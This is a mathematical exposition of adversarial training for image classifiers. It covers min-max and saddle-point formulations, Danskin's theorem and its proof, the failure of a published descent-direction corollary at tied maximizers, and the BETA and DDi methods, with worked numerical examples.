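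Searching for a saddle point can lead to a θ that does not minimize the worst-case loss. Ostrovskii, Barazandeh and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain*, give the example g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ³/3, with δ between −2 and 2. The worst-case loss is smallest at θ = 1, where it equals 2/3. But the only pair that passes the first-order test for a saddle point is (0, 0), where both derivatives are zero. At θ = 0, the adversary can choose δ = −2 and raise the loss to 8/3, four times the minimum.

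Finding a global minimax point is NP-hard in general, so Jin and colleagues defined a local version. A pair (θ\*, δ\*) is a local minimax point if there is a function h, with h(r) → 0 as r → 0, such that for every small enough r, every θ within r of θ\* and every δ within r of δ\*,

g(θ\*, δ) ≤ g(θ\*, δ\*) ≤ max over δ′ within h(r) of δ\* of g(θ, δ′).

The definition of a saddle point holds δ\* fixed while the trainer tries other parameters, but the definition of a local minimax point lets the adversary respond to each change in θ. The function h allows the response to be larger than the change, as long as both shrink together. Take g(θ, δ) = −θ² + 5θδ − δ² at (0, 0). With δ held at 0, any change in θ lowers the loss, so this is not a saddle point. But the adversary can respond with δ = 5θ/2, which makes the loss 5.25θ², so no small change helps the trainer and (0, 0) is a local minimax point.

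Jin and colleagues also proved that some problems have no local minimax point, and (θ − δ)² on the square is one of them. At (0, 1), for instance, the trainer can lower the loss by moving θ towards 1 if the adversary can only answer near δ = 1. The answer that would raise the loss, δ = −1, is outside any small neighbourhood of 1. In adversarial training, the local maxima that PGD finds are also far apart, so the adversary's best answer to a small change in θ may be a very different perturbation.

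### The guarantee and its limits

The guarantee that Mądry and colleagues draw from their formulation does not require a saddle point. If the loss is small at the worst δ in S, it is small at every δ in S, so no permitted attack succeeds. Any θ with a small enough worst-case loss provides this guarantee, even if it is not the minimizer.

When a classifier errs, some other label has at least as much probability as the correct one. The correct label then has probability at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy loss is at least log 2, or about 0.693. If an example's worst-case loss is below 0.693, no δ in S can cause an error on it. The share of examples on which a permitted perturbation can cause an error is therefore at most ρ(θ)/0.693, where ρ(θ) is the robust loss. A robust loss of 0.07 would limit this share to about 10%, while one above 0.693 would give no limit.

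Whether a network can reach such a low value depends on its architecture. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD on MNIST, they ended up giving every image the same label, although ordinary training could make these networks accurate. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network had 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. It misclassified the other 54.2% of the test images, so its robust loss on the test set must be at least 0.38.

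The guarantee covers only the chosen S. The MNIST network, trained with ε = 0.3, lost accuracy sharply when the attacker's radius was slightly larger. The guarantee also concerns the true maximum, whereas PGD finds only a lower bound. With S unchanged, the same network was 93.2% accurate against a single 40-step run of PGD and 89.3% accurate against 20 runs of 100 steps. PGD reached similar losses from as many as 100,000 different starting points per image. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that no attack based on gradients would find much better maxima, but they acknowledged that isolated ones might exist.

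The guarantee also does not carry over from the training images to new ones. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) describes robust overfitting, a common pattern in which, after a certain point in training, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on the test images.

### An adversary with the wrong objective

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to the loss that the adversary maximizes. The aim is to reduce classification errors, but both players use cross-entropy as a substitute, which is an upper bound on the error (after division by log 2). Minimizing this bound works for the trainer because it limits how large the error can be. But the adversary maximizes the bound, which need not increase the error.

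Cevher, one of the co-authors, illustrates this in his lecture slides with four classes, the first of which is correct. One perturbation produces the probabilities (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0), and another produces (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25). The first causes an error and has a cross-entropy loss of 0.71. The second has a loss of 1.35, but the correct class still has the highest probability. An adversary that maximizes cross-entropy therefore picks the second perturbation and misses the one that causes an error.

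Robey and colleagues also give a complete example, in which a linear classifier assigns an input (x₁, x₂) the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁ for three classes. The input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the perturbation δ may have Euclidean length up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is largest at δ = (0, 0.8), where the loss is 0.970, but the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still correct. At δ = (0.57, 0.57) the loss is only 0.920, but the scores are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier wrongly predicts the third class.

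With two classes the problem disappears, because the classifier errs exactly when the loss reaches log 2 (counting an even split as an error). With k classes the classifier can still be correct at any loss below log k, which is 2.30 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The bound ρ(θ)/0.693 still holds if the inner maximization is exact, so Robey and colleagues go too far when they conclude that using cross-entropy voids all guarantees on robustness. Their objection matters when the robust loss is too large for the bound to be informative, as it is on CIFAR-10.

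### BETA

The alternative that Robey and colleagues propose gives the players different objectives. The trainer still minimizes cross-entropy. The adversary maximizes the negative margin, which is the score of a wrong class j minus the score of the correct class y:

M(δ)ⱼ = f(x + δ)ⱼ − f(x + δ)_y.

If the largest value over all j ≠ y and all δ in S is positive, the δ that attains it causes an error, and if it is negative, no δ in S does. The attack, BETA ("best targeted attack"), runs a separate gradient ascent for each wrong class, projects each δ back into S and keeps the one with the largest margin. With ten classes, it runs nine ascents per example. Each ascent may still stop short of the maximum, so BETA corrects the objective, but the inner problem remains hard to solve.

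Separate objectives also affect the gradient. The trainer's loss at the adversary's choice is no longer the maximum of that loss over S, so Danskin's theorem, which gives the derivatives of a maximum, does not apply to it directly.

Robey and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and a ResNet-18, a standard image network. The table shows test accuracy in percent for the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out data, and for the last one. The number after each method is the number of attack steps. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size.

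| Training | Clean, best | PGD-10, best | PGD-10, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 83.71 | 46.74 | 39.90 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| BETA-10 | 85.37 | 45.67 | 45.39 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA-20 | 82.11 | 49.96 | 48.67 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

Under the PGD-10 attack, accuracy falls by 6.84 points from the best checkpoint to the last after PGD-10 training, and by 0.28 points after BETA-10 training. BETA-10 has no advantage at the best checkpoint under either PGD-10 or APGD, so its benefit is that the trainer does not have to stop at the right moment. The size of this benefit depends on the attack, since under APGD the fall after PGD-10 training is only 1.74 points. The network from the last PGD-10 checkpoint also did better against APGD than against PGD-10, which is odd because APGD is the stronger attack. This is a reason not to rely on small differences in the table.

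As a test of trained networks, BETA gave accuracy estimates for nine leading CIFAR-10 models that were within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and it ran about five times faster.

These results are from 2023, and their explanation is still open. Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the adversary's use of cross-entropy. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* links it to kinks in the worst-case loss, and its method reduces the overfitting by smoothing that loss. This suggests that the adversary's objective is not the only cause.

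The trainer's objective, which BETA does not change, is also in doubt. Frank and Niles-Weed cite a proof that, for a family of losses used in practice, minimizing the worst-case loss need not minimize the worst-case error. Their paper *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) shows that it can do so for the ρ-margin loss, which never exceeds 1, again with two classes and unrestricted functions.

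Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), repeats the case for separate objectives, but the original min-max formulation remains in use. *S2O* (2026), for example, starts from it and adds statistics of the network's weights to adversarial training.

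## What Danskin's theorem says and what it requires

Danskin's theorem gives the directional derivatives of a maximum. It came out of Cold War military planning. Danskin (1967), in *The Theory of Max-Min and its Application to Weapons Allocation Problems*, says he met his first max-min problem in about 1951 at the RAND Corporation. In that problem, one side places anti-missile defences around its cities, and the other sees where they are before aiming its missiles. The defender wants to save as much of the cities' total value as possible, knowing that the attacker will choose the most damaging targets. The same structure appears when a country divides its spending between land-based Minuteman missiles and Polaris submarines, because such forces are too large to hide and an opponent can fit its countermeasures to the mix.

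In a 1966 paper on these problems, Danskin pointed out that they are not games in the usual sense, because the defender builds in concrete long before the battle and the attacker knows exactly what the defences are. In adversarial training, the trainer is the defender and likewise moves first. The paper analyses the defender's problem using what its abstract calls a new kind of derivative.

A small case shows why an ordinary derivative is not enough. City A is worth 3, city B is worth 2, and the attacker has one missile. The defender puts a share θ of its defences at A and the rest at B, and a share s at a city stops a missile aimed there with probability s. The expected loss is 3(1 − θ) if the attacker aims at A and 2θ if it aims at B, so the worst-case loss is

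φ(θ) = max(3(1 − θ), 2θ).

φ is smallest at θ = 0.6, where either target gives the defender a loss of 1.2. The graph of φ has a kink there, so φ has no derivative at the minimum the defender is looking for.

### The statement

Let the perturbation set S be non-empty and compact. Suppose that g(θ, δ) is continuous, that it is differentiable in θ for every δ in S, and that its gradient ∇_θ g(θ, δ) is continuous in θ and δ jointly. Jointly means that if θₙ → θ and δₙ → δ at the same time, by any route, then ∇_θ g(θₙ, δₙ) → ∇_θ g(θ, δ). Write δ\*(θ) for the maximizer set, which contains every δ in S that attains the maximum φ(θ). Then φ has a directional derivative at every θ in every direction h, and

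φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in δ\*(θ) of hᵀ∇_θ g(θ, δ).

When each worst perturbation is held fixed, its loss changes at some rate as θ moves along h. The directional derivative of the worst-case loss is the largest of these rates. Perturbations that fall short of the maximum at θ don't affect it, however fast their loss grows, because their loss stays below the maximum over a short enough step.

At θ = 0.6 in the missile problem, both targets are maximizers, with slopes −3 for A and 2 for B. Moving defences towards A therefore increases the worst-case loss at rate max(−3, 2) = 2, and moving them towards B increases it at rate max(3, −2) = 3. Both rates are positive, so the worst-case loss is at a minimum. At θ = 0.5 the attacker prefers A, so the worst-case loss has slope −3.

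The theorem doesn't require g to be concave in δ or convex in θ, which matters because the loss of a deep network is neither. An example from Ostrovskii and colleagues is g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ³/3 with δ between −2 and 2, which is not concave in δ. At θ = 1 the maximizers are δ = 1 and δ = −2, both with a loss of 2/3. The derivative of g in θ is δ, so φ′(1; +1) = max(1, −2) = 1 and φ′(1; −1) = max(−1, 2) = 2. Both are positive, so the formula correctly gives θ = 1 as a local minimum of the worst-case loss, even though the two maximizers are far apart and the loss dips between them.

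Training minimizes an average over N examples. Directional derivatives add, so the average has the directional derivative

(1/N) Σᵢ max over δᵢ in δᵢ\*(θ) of hᵀ∇_θ gᵢ(θ, δᵢ),

where gᵢ is the perturbed loss on example i and δᵢ\*(θ) is its maximizer set.

### The proof

Yu (2012), in *The Differentiability of the Upper Envelop*, proves the theorem by bounding the rate of change of φ from below and from above. Under the conditions just given, the argument needs only first-year analysis. Fix θ and h, and for t > 0 let

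q(t) = [φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)] / t.

The task is to show that q(t) tends to the maximum in the formula as t shrinks to 0.

For the lower bound, pick any maximizer δ₀ at θ and keep it while θ moves. The adversary can do at least as well as δ₀ at the new parameters, so φ(θ + th) ≥ g(θ + th, δ₀), while φ(θ) = g(θ, δ₀). Hence

q(t) ≥ [g(θ + th, δ₀) − g(θ, δ₀)] / t.

The right side tends to hᵀ∇_θ g(θ, δ₀). This holds for every maximizer δ₀, so in the limit q(t) can't fall below the largest of these slopes. Yu notes that this half needs no assumption about the shape of S.

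The upper bound uses the adversary's choices after the move. Take a sequence tₙ → 0 along which q(tₙ) approaches the largest limit it can have. For each n, let δₙ be a maximizer at θ + tₙh, which exists because g is continuous and S is compact. At the old parameters δₙ was available but perhaps not the best choice, so φ(θ) ≥ g(θ, δₙ). Therefore

q(tₙ) ≤ [g(θ + tₙh, δₙ) − g(θ, δₙ)] / tₙ = hᵀ∇_θ g(θ + sₙh, δₙ)

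for some sₙ between 0 and tₙ, by the mean value theorem.

Since S is compact, some subsequence of the δₙ converges to a point δ̄ in S. Along it, sₙ goes to 0, and joint continuity gives

hᵀ∇_θ g(θ + sₙh, δₙ) → hᵀ∇_θ g(θ, δ̄).

We still need to check that δ̄ is a maximizer at θ. For every δ in S, g(θ + tₙh, δₙ) ≥ g(θ + tₙh, δ), because δₙ is a maximizer at θ + tₙh. Letting n → ∞ gives g(θ, δ̄) ≥ g(θ, δ). So hᵀ∇_θ g(θ, δ̄) is one of the slopes in the formula, and the largest limit of q(tₙ) is at most the largest slope. This upper bound equals the lower bound, which proves the theorem.

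### A single maximizer

When δ\*(θ) contains only one perturbation δ\*, the maximum has only one candidate, and φ′(θ; h) = hᵀ∇_θ g(θ, δ\*) for every h. The worst-case loss then has an ordinary gradient:

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ\*).

The training loop computes this vector if PGD finds δ\*. A function of several variables can have directional derivatives that are linear in h without being differentiable. But φ is also Lipschitz continuous near any θ, because ∇_θ g is bounded over a closed ball of parameters and the compact set S. In finitely many dimensions, these two properties together make φ differentiable.

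φ is differentiable at θ exactly when all the maximizers have the same parameter gradient. A tie is a value of θ at which these gradients differ. Adding the directional derivative formula for h to the formula for −h shows why φ is not differentiable at a tie. The sum is the largest value of hᵀ∇_θ g(θ, δ) over the maximizers minus the smallest. If φ is differentiable at θ, this sum is zero for every h, so all the gradients are equal.

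The same sum is never negative for any training example, so the total over all N examples is zero only if each example's sum is zero. Ties on different examples therefore can't cancel, and a tie on a single image puts a kink in the average loss over the whole training set.

### Why the movement of the perturbation drops out

The chain rule gave the loop's gradient a second term, (dδ\*(θ)/dθ)ᵀ∇_δ g, which accounts for how the perturbation changes with the parameters. The single-maximizer formula has no such term. If δ\* lies in the interior of S, the term vanishes because ∇_δ g is zero there. But the worst perturbation of an image usually lies on the boundary of the box, where ∇_δ g need not be zero.

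Suppose that δ\*(θ) varies smoothly and keep θ fixed in the loss while the perturbation follows the path δ\*(θ + th). Every point on this path belongs to S, and δ\*(θ) is the best point of S at θ, so the function

t ↦ g(θ, δ\*(θ + th))

has its maximum at t = 0. It is defined for t on both sides of 0, so its derivative there is zero. By the chain rule that derivative is hᵀ times the missing term. The argument works equally well on the boundary and in the interior.

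In the box, this happens coordinate by coordinate. If a coordinate of ∇_δ g is nonzero, the same coordinate of δ\* lies on a face of the box and stays there under small changes in θ. If a coordinate of δ\* can move freely, that coordinate of ∇_δ g is zero. If S is a Euclidean ball instead, δ\* can move along the curved surface, but ∇_δ g points straight outward, perpendicular to that movement.

Danskin's theorem does not require δ\*(θ) to be differentiable. Let g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ⁴/4 with δ between −1 and 1. For θ in the same range, the single maximizer δ\*(θ) is the cube root of θ, which has infinite slope at θ = 0. The worst-case loss is ¾|θ|^(4/3), and its derivative at θ = 0 is 0, the same as the derivative of g with respect to θ at δ\*(0) = 0.

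With δ\* held fixed, g(θ, δ\*) has the same value and gradient as φ at θ, but away from θ the adversary can switch to a better perturbation, so φ generally lies above. In the last example, g(θ, 0) is zero for every θ, while φ(θ) is positive everywhere except at θ = 0. Mądry and colleagues are therefore not quite right when they explain the theorem by saying that the two functions are locally the same.

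Economists call the single-maximizer formula the envelope theorem. If a firm chooses its output to maximize profit, a small rise in the selling price raises profit at a rate equal to current output, as though the firm did not adjust its output. *The Converse Envelope Theorem* (2022) traces the theorem from Harold Hotelling's work in 1932 through Paul Samuelson's in 1947, and lists Danskin among those who generalized it.

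Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed that the formula holds wherever the maximized value is differentiable, whatever the set of choices. This follows from the lower bound in the proof above. If φ is differentiable at θ and δ₀ is any maximizer, then hᵀ∇φ(θ) ≥ hᵀ∇_θ g(θ, δ₀) for every h. Replacing h by −h reverses the inequality, so the two gradients are equal. The 2015 proposition by Huang and colleagues has the same form. Milgrom and Segal's result still requires g to be differentiable in θ at the maximizer, which the proof by Huang and colleagues did not establish, and it does not apply where φ is not differentiable.

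### A check on the linear classifier

For logistic regression, the gradient at the worst perturbation equals the gradient of the closed form, as long as no weight is zero. For example, in the earlier case with w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5), y = 1 and ε = 0.1, the only maximizer is δ\* = (−0.1, 0.1), which gives the input (0.9, 0.6) and a margin of 1.2.

With δ\* held fixed, the gradient of log(1 + exp(−wᵀ(x + δ\*))) in w is −σ · (x + δ\*), where σ = 1/(1 + e^1.2) ≈ 0.2315. This gives

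−0.2315 · (0.9, 0.6) ≈ (−0.208, −0.139).

With the same σ, the gradient of the closed form is σ · (−x + 0.1 · sign(w)) = 0.2315 · (−0.9, −0.6), which is the same vector. Raising the first weight from 2 to 2.01 lowers φ by 0.00208, a rate of 0.208, which matches the gradient's first component. The gradient on the clean input is (−0.182, −0.091), so training on the perturbed input changes both the length and the direction of the step.

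In this example, δ\* stays at the same corner of the box when the weights change slightly. If the perturbation instead has a Euclidean limit of 0.1, δ\* changes whenever w changes direction. It equals −0.1 · w/‖w‖₂ ≈ (−0.089, 0.045), and the gradient with δ\* held fixed is about (−0.199, −0.119). Differentiating log(1 + exp(−wᵀx + 0.1‖w‖₂)), which accounts for the dependence of δ\* on w, gives the same vector.

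Ties occur in the ℓ∞ case exactly when a weight is zero. If wᵢ is nonzero, the best δᵢ is unique and is either −ε or ε. If wᵢ is zero, every δᵢ from −ε to ε is equally good, and coordinate i of the gradient −σ · (x + δ) depends on which one is chosen.

At w = (1.5, 0), for instance, the adversary sets δ₁ = −0.1 but may choose any δ₂ from −0.1 to 0.1. The margin is 1.35 and σ is about 0.206. The second coordinate of the gradient ranges from −0.124 to −0.082, depending on δ₂. By Danskin's formula, φ changes at rate −0.082 as w₂ increases from zero and at rate 0.124 as it decreases. The closed form gives the same two rates, since 0.1|w₂| has slope 0.1 for positive w₂ and −0.1 for negative w₂.

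The norm in the worst-case loss can push weights to exactly zero, as the lasso does, even though a weight drawn at random is almost never zero. The minimizer can therefore lie exactly where maximizers tie, as the best defence does in the missile problem. At a tie, Danskin's formula involves every maximizer, and Mądry and colleagues' corollary that any single maximizer gives a descent direction is false.

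### What goes wrong without the conditions

Compactness guarantees that worst perturbations have somewhere to converge. Let S be the interval from 0 up to but not including 1, and let

g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ(1 − δ).

At θ = 0 the only maximizer is δ = 0, where the slope in θ is 0, so the formula gives φ′(0; +1) = 0. But for a small positive θ, the adversary does best by pushing δ towards 1, and the loss approaches θ. The worst-case loss, taken as a least upper bound, is max(0, θ), so its actual rate of increase at θ = 0 in the positive direction is 1. The formula gives this value if the missing endpoint is added, because δ = 1 is then a second maximizer at θ = 0, with slope 1.

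Yu also gives a version without compactness. It requires the difference quotients of g in θ to converge uniformly over δ, and it replaces maximizers with sequences of perturbations whose losses approach the supremum. In the example, a sequence of δ tending to 1 has this property, and its slopes tend to 1, the correct rate.

Joint continuity is a stronger demand than continuity in each variable separately. Let δ range over the compact interval from 0 to 1, and let

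g(θ, δ) = 2θ²δ / (θ² + δ²), with g(0, 0) = 0.

This function is continuous, and it is differentiable in θ for each δ. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximizer and every slope is 0, so the formula gives a rate of 0. But for θ between −1 and 1 the adversary can choose δ = |θ|, which makes the loss |θ|, the largest possible value, so the worst-case loss rises from zero at rate 1 in both directions. The slope of g in θ, evaluated along the path δ = θ, is 1 for every positive θ and drops to 0 at the origin. The last step of the upper bound fails at the origin because the slopes at the moving maximizers do not converge to the slope at their limit.

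Mądry and colleagues' statement of the theorem requires the θ-gradient to be continuous but not g itself, so a maximizer may not exist. Suppose that δ ranges from 0 to 1 and that, for every θ, g equals δ when δ < 1 and 0 when δ = 1. The θ-gradient is zero everywhere and therefore continuous, but no δ attains the least upper bound of 1, so the maximizer set is empty. Cevher's statement requires g to be continuous. Yu requires slightly less, allowing g to jump as δ varies provided that its value at the jump is at least as high as its values nearby.

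The set S must also stay the same as θ changes. For example, if δ can range from 0 to θ and g(θ, δ) = δ, then φ(θ) = θ for positive θ, so the derivative of φ is 1 even though g does not depend on θ.

Adversarial training with cross-entropy meets most of these requirements. The ℓ∞ ball includes its faces, so it is compact, and its radius does not depend on the parameters. A network built from smooth functions such as the hyperbolic tangent also has a jointly continuous gradient, so the theorem applies to it exactly. Mądry and colleagues' networks lack this continuity because they contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, z) and have a kink at zero.

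### The convex version

Dimitri Bertsekas proved a version in his 1971 doctoral thesis that replaces differentiability in θ with convexity. Instead of a gradient it uses subgradients. A vector v is a subgradient of a convex function f at θ if

f(θ′) ≥ f(θ) + vᵀ(θ′ − θ) for every θ′,

so that the flat surface with slope v touches the graph at θ and never rises above it. The subdifferential ∂f(θ) is the set of all subgradients. For max(−θ, 2θ) at θ = 0 it is the interval from −1 to 2.

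Suppose that S is compact, and that g is continuous and also convex in θ for each δ. Then φ is convex, and

∂φ(θ) = the convex hull of all ∂_θ g(θ, δ) with δ in δ\*(θ).

The convex hull of a set consists of all weighted averages of its points. If g is differentiable in θ, the points here are the gradients at the maximizers. For the linear classifier at w = (1.5, 0), the hull is the line segment from (−0.185, −0.124) to (−0.185, −0.082).

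This formula agrees with the one for directional derivatives. In *Steepest Descent for Optimization Problems with Nondifferentiable Cost Functionals*, Bertsekas and Mitter use the fact that a convex function's directional derivative along h is the largest value of hᵀv over its subgradients v. Averaging gradients can't raise the largest value of hᵀv, so the maximum over their convex hull equals the maximum over the gradients themselves.

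Convexity makes joint continuity of the gradient unnecessary. In a proof that Yu takes from a textbook by Jean-Pierre Aubin, one fixes a number c slightly below φ′(θ; h) and considers, for each t > 0, the set of δ with

[g(θ + th, δ) − φ(θ)] / t ≥ c.

Each of these sets is closed and contains the maximizers at θ + th. By convexity, the left side never increases as t shrinks, so the sets are nested. Nested, non-empty closed subsets of a compact set have a point in common. Multiplying the inequality by t and letting t shrink to zero shows that this common δ is a maximizer at θ, and the loss at this δ has slope at least c along h. The argument covers losses with kinks, such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y wᵀx) used in support vector machines.

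The convex version has a practical attraction. If δ\* is any maximizer at θ, then ∇_θ g(θ, δ\*) is a subgradient of φ, because

φ(θ′) ≥ g(θ′, δ\*) ≥ φ(θ) + ∇_θ g(θ, δ\*)ᵀ(θ′ − θ).

One maximizer is enough for this, even when several are tied. Cevher's slides describe the adversarial training loop as stochastic subgradient descent, with each subgradient computed from one perturbation in this way. They also note that the problem is not convex in the parameters in general. Without convexity the second inequality can fail, so the theorem does not guarantee that the computed vector is a subgradient.

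The small network with two hidden units from the discussion of saddle points shows how badly the subgradient claim can fail. Its score is v₁ · max(0, u₁x) + v₂ · max(0, u₂x). Suppose x = 1 with label +1, and the adversary can add a perturbation δ of size up to 0.1. When all four weights are zero, the score is zero for every δ, so every δ is a maximizer and the worst-case loss is 0.693. Near this point the score is a sum of products of two small weights, so the parameter gradient is zero at every δ, and the convex hull of these gradients contains only the zero vector. If zero were a subgradient, no other weights could give a lower worst-case loss, but with u₁ = v₁ = 1 and u₂ = v₂ = −1 the score equals the input, so the worst-case margin is 0.9 and the worst-case loss is 0.341.

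## Why the gradient at one worst-case perturbation may not give a descent direction

Danskin's formula gives the slope of the worst-case loss φ in every direction, but each training step moves only against the gradient at the perturbation that PGD returned. Let δ̄ be any maximizer at θ, and suppose that ∇_θ g(θ, δ̄) is not zero. In Corollary A.2, a corollary to Danskin's theorem, Mądry and colleagues claim that −∇_θ g(θ, δ̄) is a descent direction for φ. This is true when all the maximizers at θ have the same parameter gradient, but it can be false when their gradients differ.

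### The proof and its error

The proof sets h = ∇_θ g(θ, δ̄) and puts this direction into Danskin's formula:

φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in δ\*(θ) of hᵀ∇_θ g(θ, δ) ≥ hᵀ∇_θ g(θ, δ̄) = ‖h‖² ≥ 0.

The inequality in the middle holds because δ̄ is one of the maximizers, so the maximum is at least the value at δ̄. The next equality holds because the gradient at δ̄ is h. If h is not zero, the slope is strictly positive. Mądry and colleagues conclude from this that they have a descent direction.

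Each step of the proof before the conclusion is correct, but together they show only that the worst-case loss φ increases when the parameters move along h, the gradient at one worst-case perturbation. Training moves the parameters along −h, and the proof does not compute the directional derivative of φ in that direction. Where φ is not differentiable, it can increase along both h and −h.

The missing slope also comes from Danskin's formula:

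φ′(θ; −h) = max over δ in δ\*(θ) of −hᵀ∇_θ g(θ, δ) = −min over δ in δ\*(θ) of hᵀ∇_θ g(θ, δ).

The minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum, so whether −h is a descent direction depends on the smallest value of hᵀ∇_θ g(θ, δ) over the maximizers δ. This product is ‖h‖² at δ̄, but it may be negative at another maximizer. So −h is a descent direction exactly when the product is positive at every maximizer, which means that h makes an acute angle with the gradient at each of them. If there are only two different gradients, a and b, then choosing either one as h gives the same condition, aᵀb > 0, so −a and −b are either both descent directions or neither is.

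Cevher, a co-author of the paper that found the error, refutes the corollary with a very small example:

φ(θ) = max over δ from −1 to 1 of θδ = |θ|.

At θ = 0, every δ is a maximizer. The gradient at δ = 1 is 1, so the corollary implies that decreasing θ should lower φ(θ) = |θ|, but φ increases in both directions. No direction can lower φ here because θ = 0 is already the minimum, but adding a second parameter gives an example of the same failure at a point that is not a minimum.

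### A tie away from the minimum

Let δ again range from −1 to 1, and let

g(θ, δ) = θ₁ + 2δθ₂, so that φ(θ) = θ₁ + 2|θ₂|.

At θ = (1, 0) the worst-case loss is 1, and any decrease in θ₁ lowers it. Since θ₂ is zero, the loss does not depend on δ, so every δ is a maximizer. The parameter gradient at δ is (1, 2δ).

Suppose that the adversary returns δ = 1, where the gradient is (1, 2). A step of size t against it leads to (1 − t, −2t). If the perturbation stayed at 1, the loss would fall to 1 − 5t. But θ₂ is now negative, so the adversary switches to δ = −1, and the worst-case loss is

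φ(1 − t, −2t) = 1 − t + 4t = 1 + 3t.

A step of 0.1 raises the loss to 1.3, and a step of 0.001 raises it to 1.003. Every step size raises the loss, and Latorre and colleagues stress that the failure does not depend on the learning rate. A step of size t in the opposite direction, along (1, 2), gives a loss of 1 + 5t. The rate of 5, derived in the corollary's proof, is the squared length of the gradient.

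Whether the gradient gives a descent direction depends on which maximizer the adversary returns. The slope of φ along −(1, 2δ) is −1 + 4|δ|, which is negative only if |δ| is less than 1/4. The loss is flat in δ at this θ, so PGD returns its starting point, and a starting point drawn uniformly at random gives a descent direction with probability 1/4. If the adversary could choose only between −1 and 1, neither would give a descent direction.

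### The same failure in a linear classifier

The example looks contrived, but logistic regression reproduces it. Take a single training example x = (0.15, 0) with label y = 1 and ε = 0.1, and let the current weights be w = (1.5, 0). The first feature carries a weak signal, and the second carries none. For positive w₁ the worst-case loss is

φ(w) = log(1 + exp(−0.05w₁ + 0.1|w₂|)).

The exponent is 0.05 times (−w₁ + 2|w₂|), which is the function from the last example with the sign of w₁ reversed.

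At w, the worst-case margin is 0.075 and the worst-case loss is 0.6564. The adversary lowers the first feature to 0.05, but because w₂ is zero, it can set the second to anything from −0.1 to 0.1. Suppose it chooses 0.1. The loss gradient at the perturbed input (0.05, 0.1) is about (−0.0241, −0.0481), and a step with learning rate 1 gives w = (1.5241, 0.0481). The loss on that input falls to 0.6535. But w₂ is now positive, so the adversary can lower the margin by setting the second feature to −0.1, and the worst-case loss rises to 0.6581.

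A tie does not always cause this failure. In an earlier example with x = (1, 0.5) and the same weights, the gradients at the tied maximizers ranged from (−0.185, −0.124) to (−0.185, −0.082). Any two of these make an acute angle, so every choice gives a descent direction. The first feature kept most of its value under attack, so the gradients all had the same larger component. With x₁ = 0.15, the attack leaves a signal of 0.05 in the first feature and can put a false signal twice as large into the second.

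### The shortest combination of gradients

When several perturbations tie for the maximum, a reliable direction to step in is −v\*, where v\* is the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients at all the maximizers. In the two-parameter example, the hull is the line segment from (1, −2) to (1, 2), so v\* = (1, 0). A step of size t along −v\* gives a worst-case loss of 1 − t.

To see why this works in general, take any other vector v in the hull. The hull also contains the points v\* + s(v − v\*) for s between 0 and 1, and none of them is shorter than v\*. Expanding the squared length for small s shows that

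vᵀv\* ≥ ‖v\*‖².

So if v\* is nonzero, it makes an acute angle with every gradient in the hull. By Danskin's formula, φ then decreases at rate ‖v\*‖² along −v\*.

For any h of length 1, the slope φ′(θ; h) is the largest value of hᵀv over the hull, so it is at least hᵀv\*, which is at least −‖v\*‖. When v\* is nonzero, the direction −v\*/‖v\*‖ attains this bound, so it is the direction of steepest descent. If v\* is zero, then φ′(θ; h) ≥ 0 for every h, so there is no descent direction.

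The shortest vector can be the gradient at a single maximizer, as it is here at δ = 0. When the adversary is limited to δ = −1 and δ = 1, the shortest vector is the average of the gradients at those two points, so finding it requires knowing both maximizers.

### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, Danskin's Descent Direction or DDi. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, describe how it computes an update:

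1. For each example in the batch, run PGD from M different starting points to get M perturbations.
2. For each m from 1 to M, compute the parameter gradient averaged over the batch, using the m-th perturbation of every example. Call it v_m.
3. Find weights α₁, …, α_M, none negative and adding up to 1, that make the vector α₁v₁ + … + α_M v_M as short as possible.
4. Scale this vector to length 1 and step against it.

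The third step is a small optimization problem. Most of the extra computation comes from the first two, which take M attacks and M gradients, while ordinary adversarial training needs one of each. In the same appendix, Raina and colleagues describe the ideal update as choosing the maximizer with the longest gradient. That would be a mistake because in the example above it selects δ = 1 or δ = −1, the two worst choices.

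The true maximizer set may be infinite, so M perturbations can miss maximizers that affect the descent direction. Suppose DDi runs on the two-parameter example with M = 2 and finds δ = 0.5 and δ = 1. The gradients are (1, 1) and (1, 2), and their shortest combination is (1, 1). The worst-case loss still rises along −(1, 1), at rate 1. The method fails in this way when all the starting points are on the same side of zero and at least 1/4 away from it. With independent uniform starts, this happens with probability 2 · (3/8)^M, which is 75% for one start, 28% for two and 1.5% for five. Latorre and colleagues prove a theorem on when the approximation gives the steepest descent direction. Latorre Gomez (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Robust Training and Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, calls DDi the first theoretically correct descent method for adversarial training. That description is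 fair when the M perturbations represent the maximizer set well enough, which is hard to check for a deep network.

Using a batch adds another restriction. Each of the B examples has M perturbations, so there are M^B ways to choose one for each example, but step 2 uses only M of them. Step 3 also gives every example the same weights, although the shortest vector for the whole batch may need different weights for different examples.

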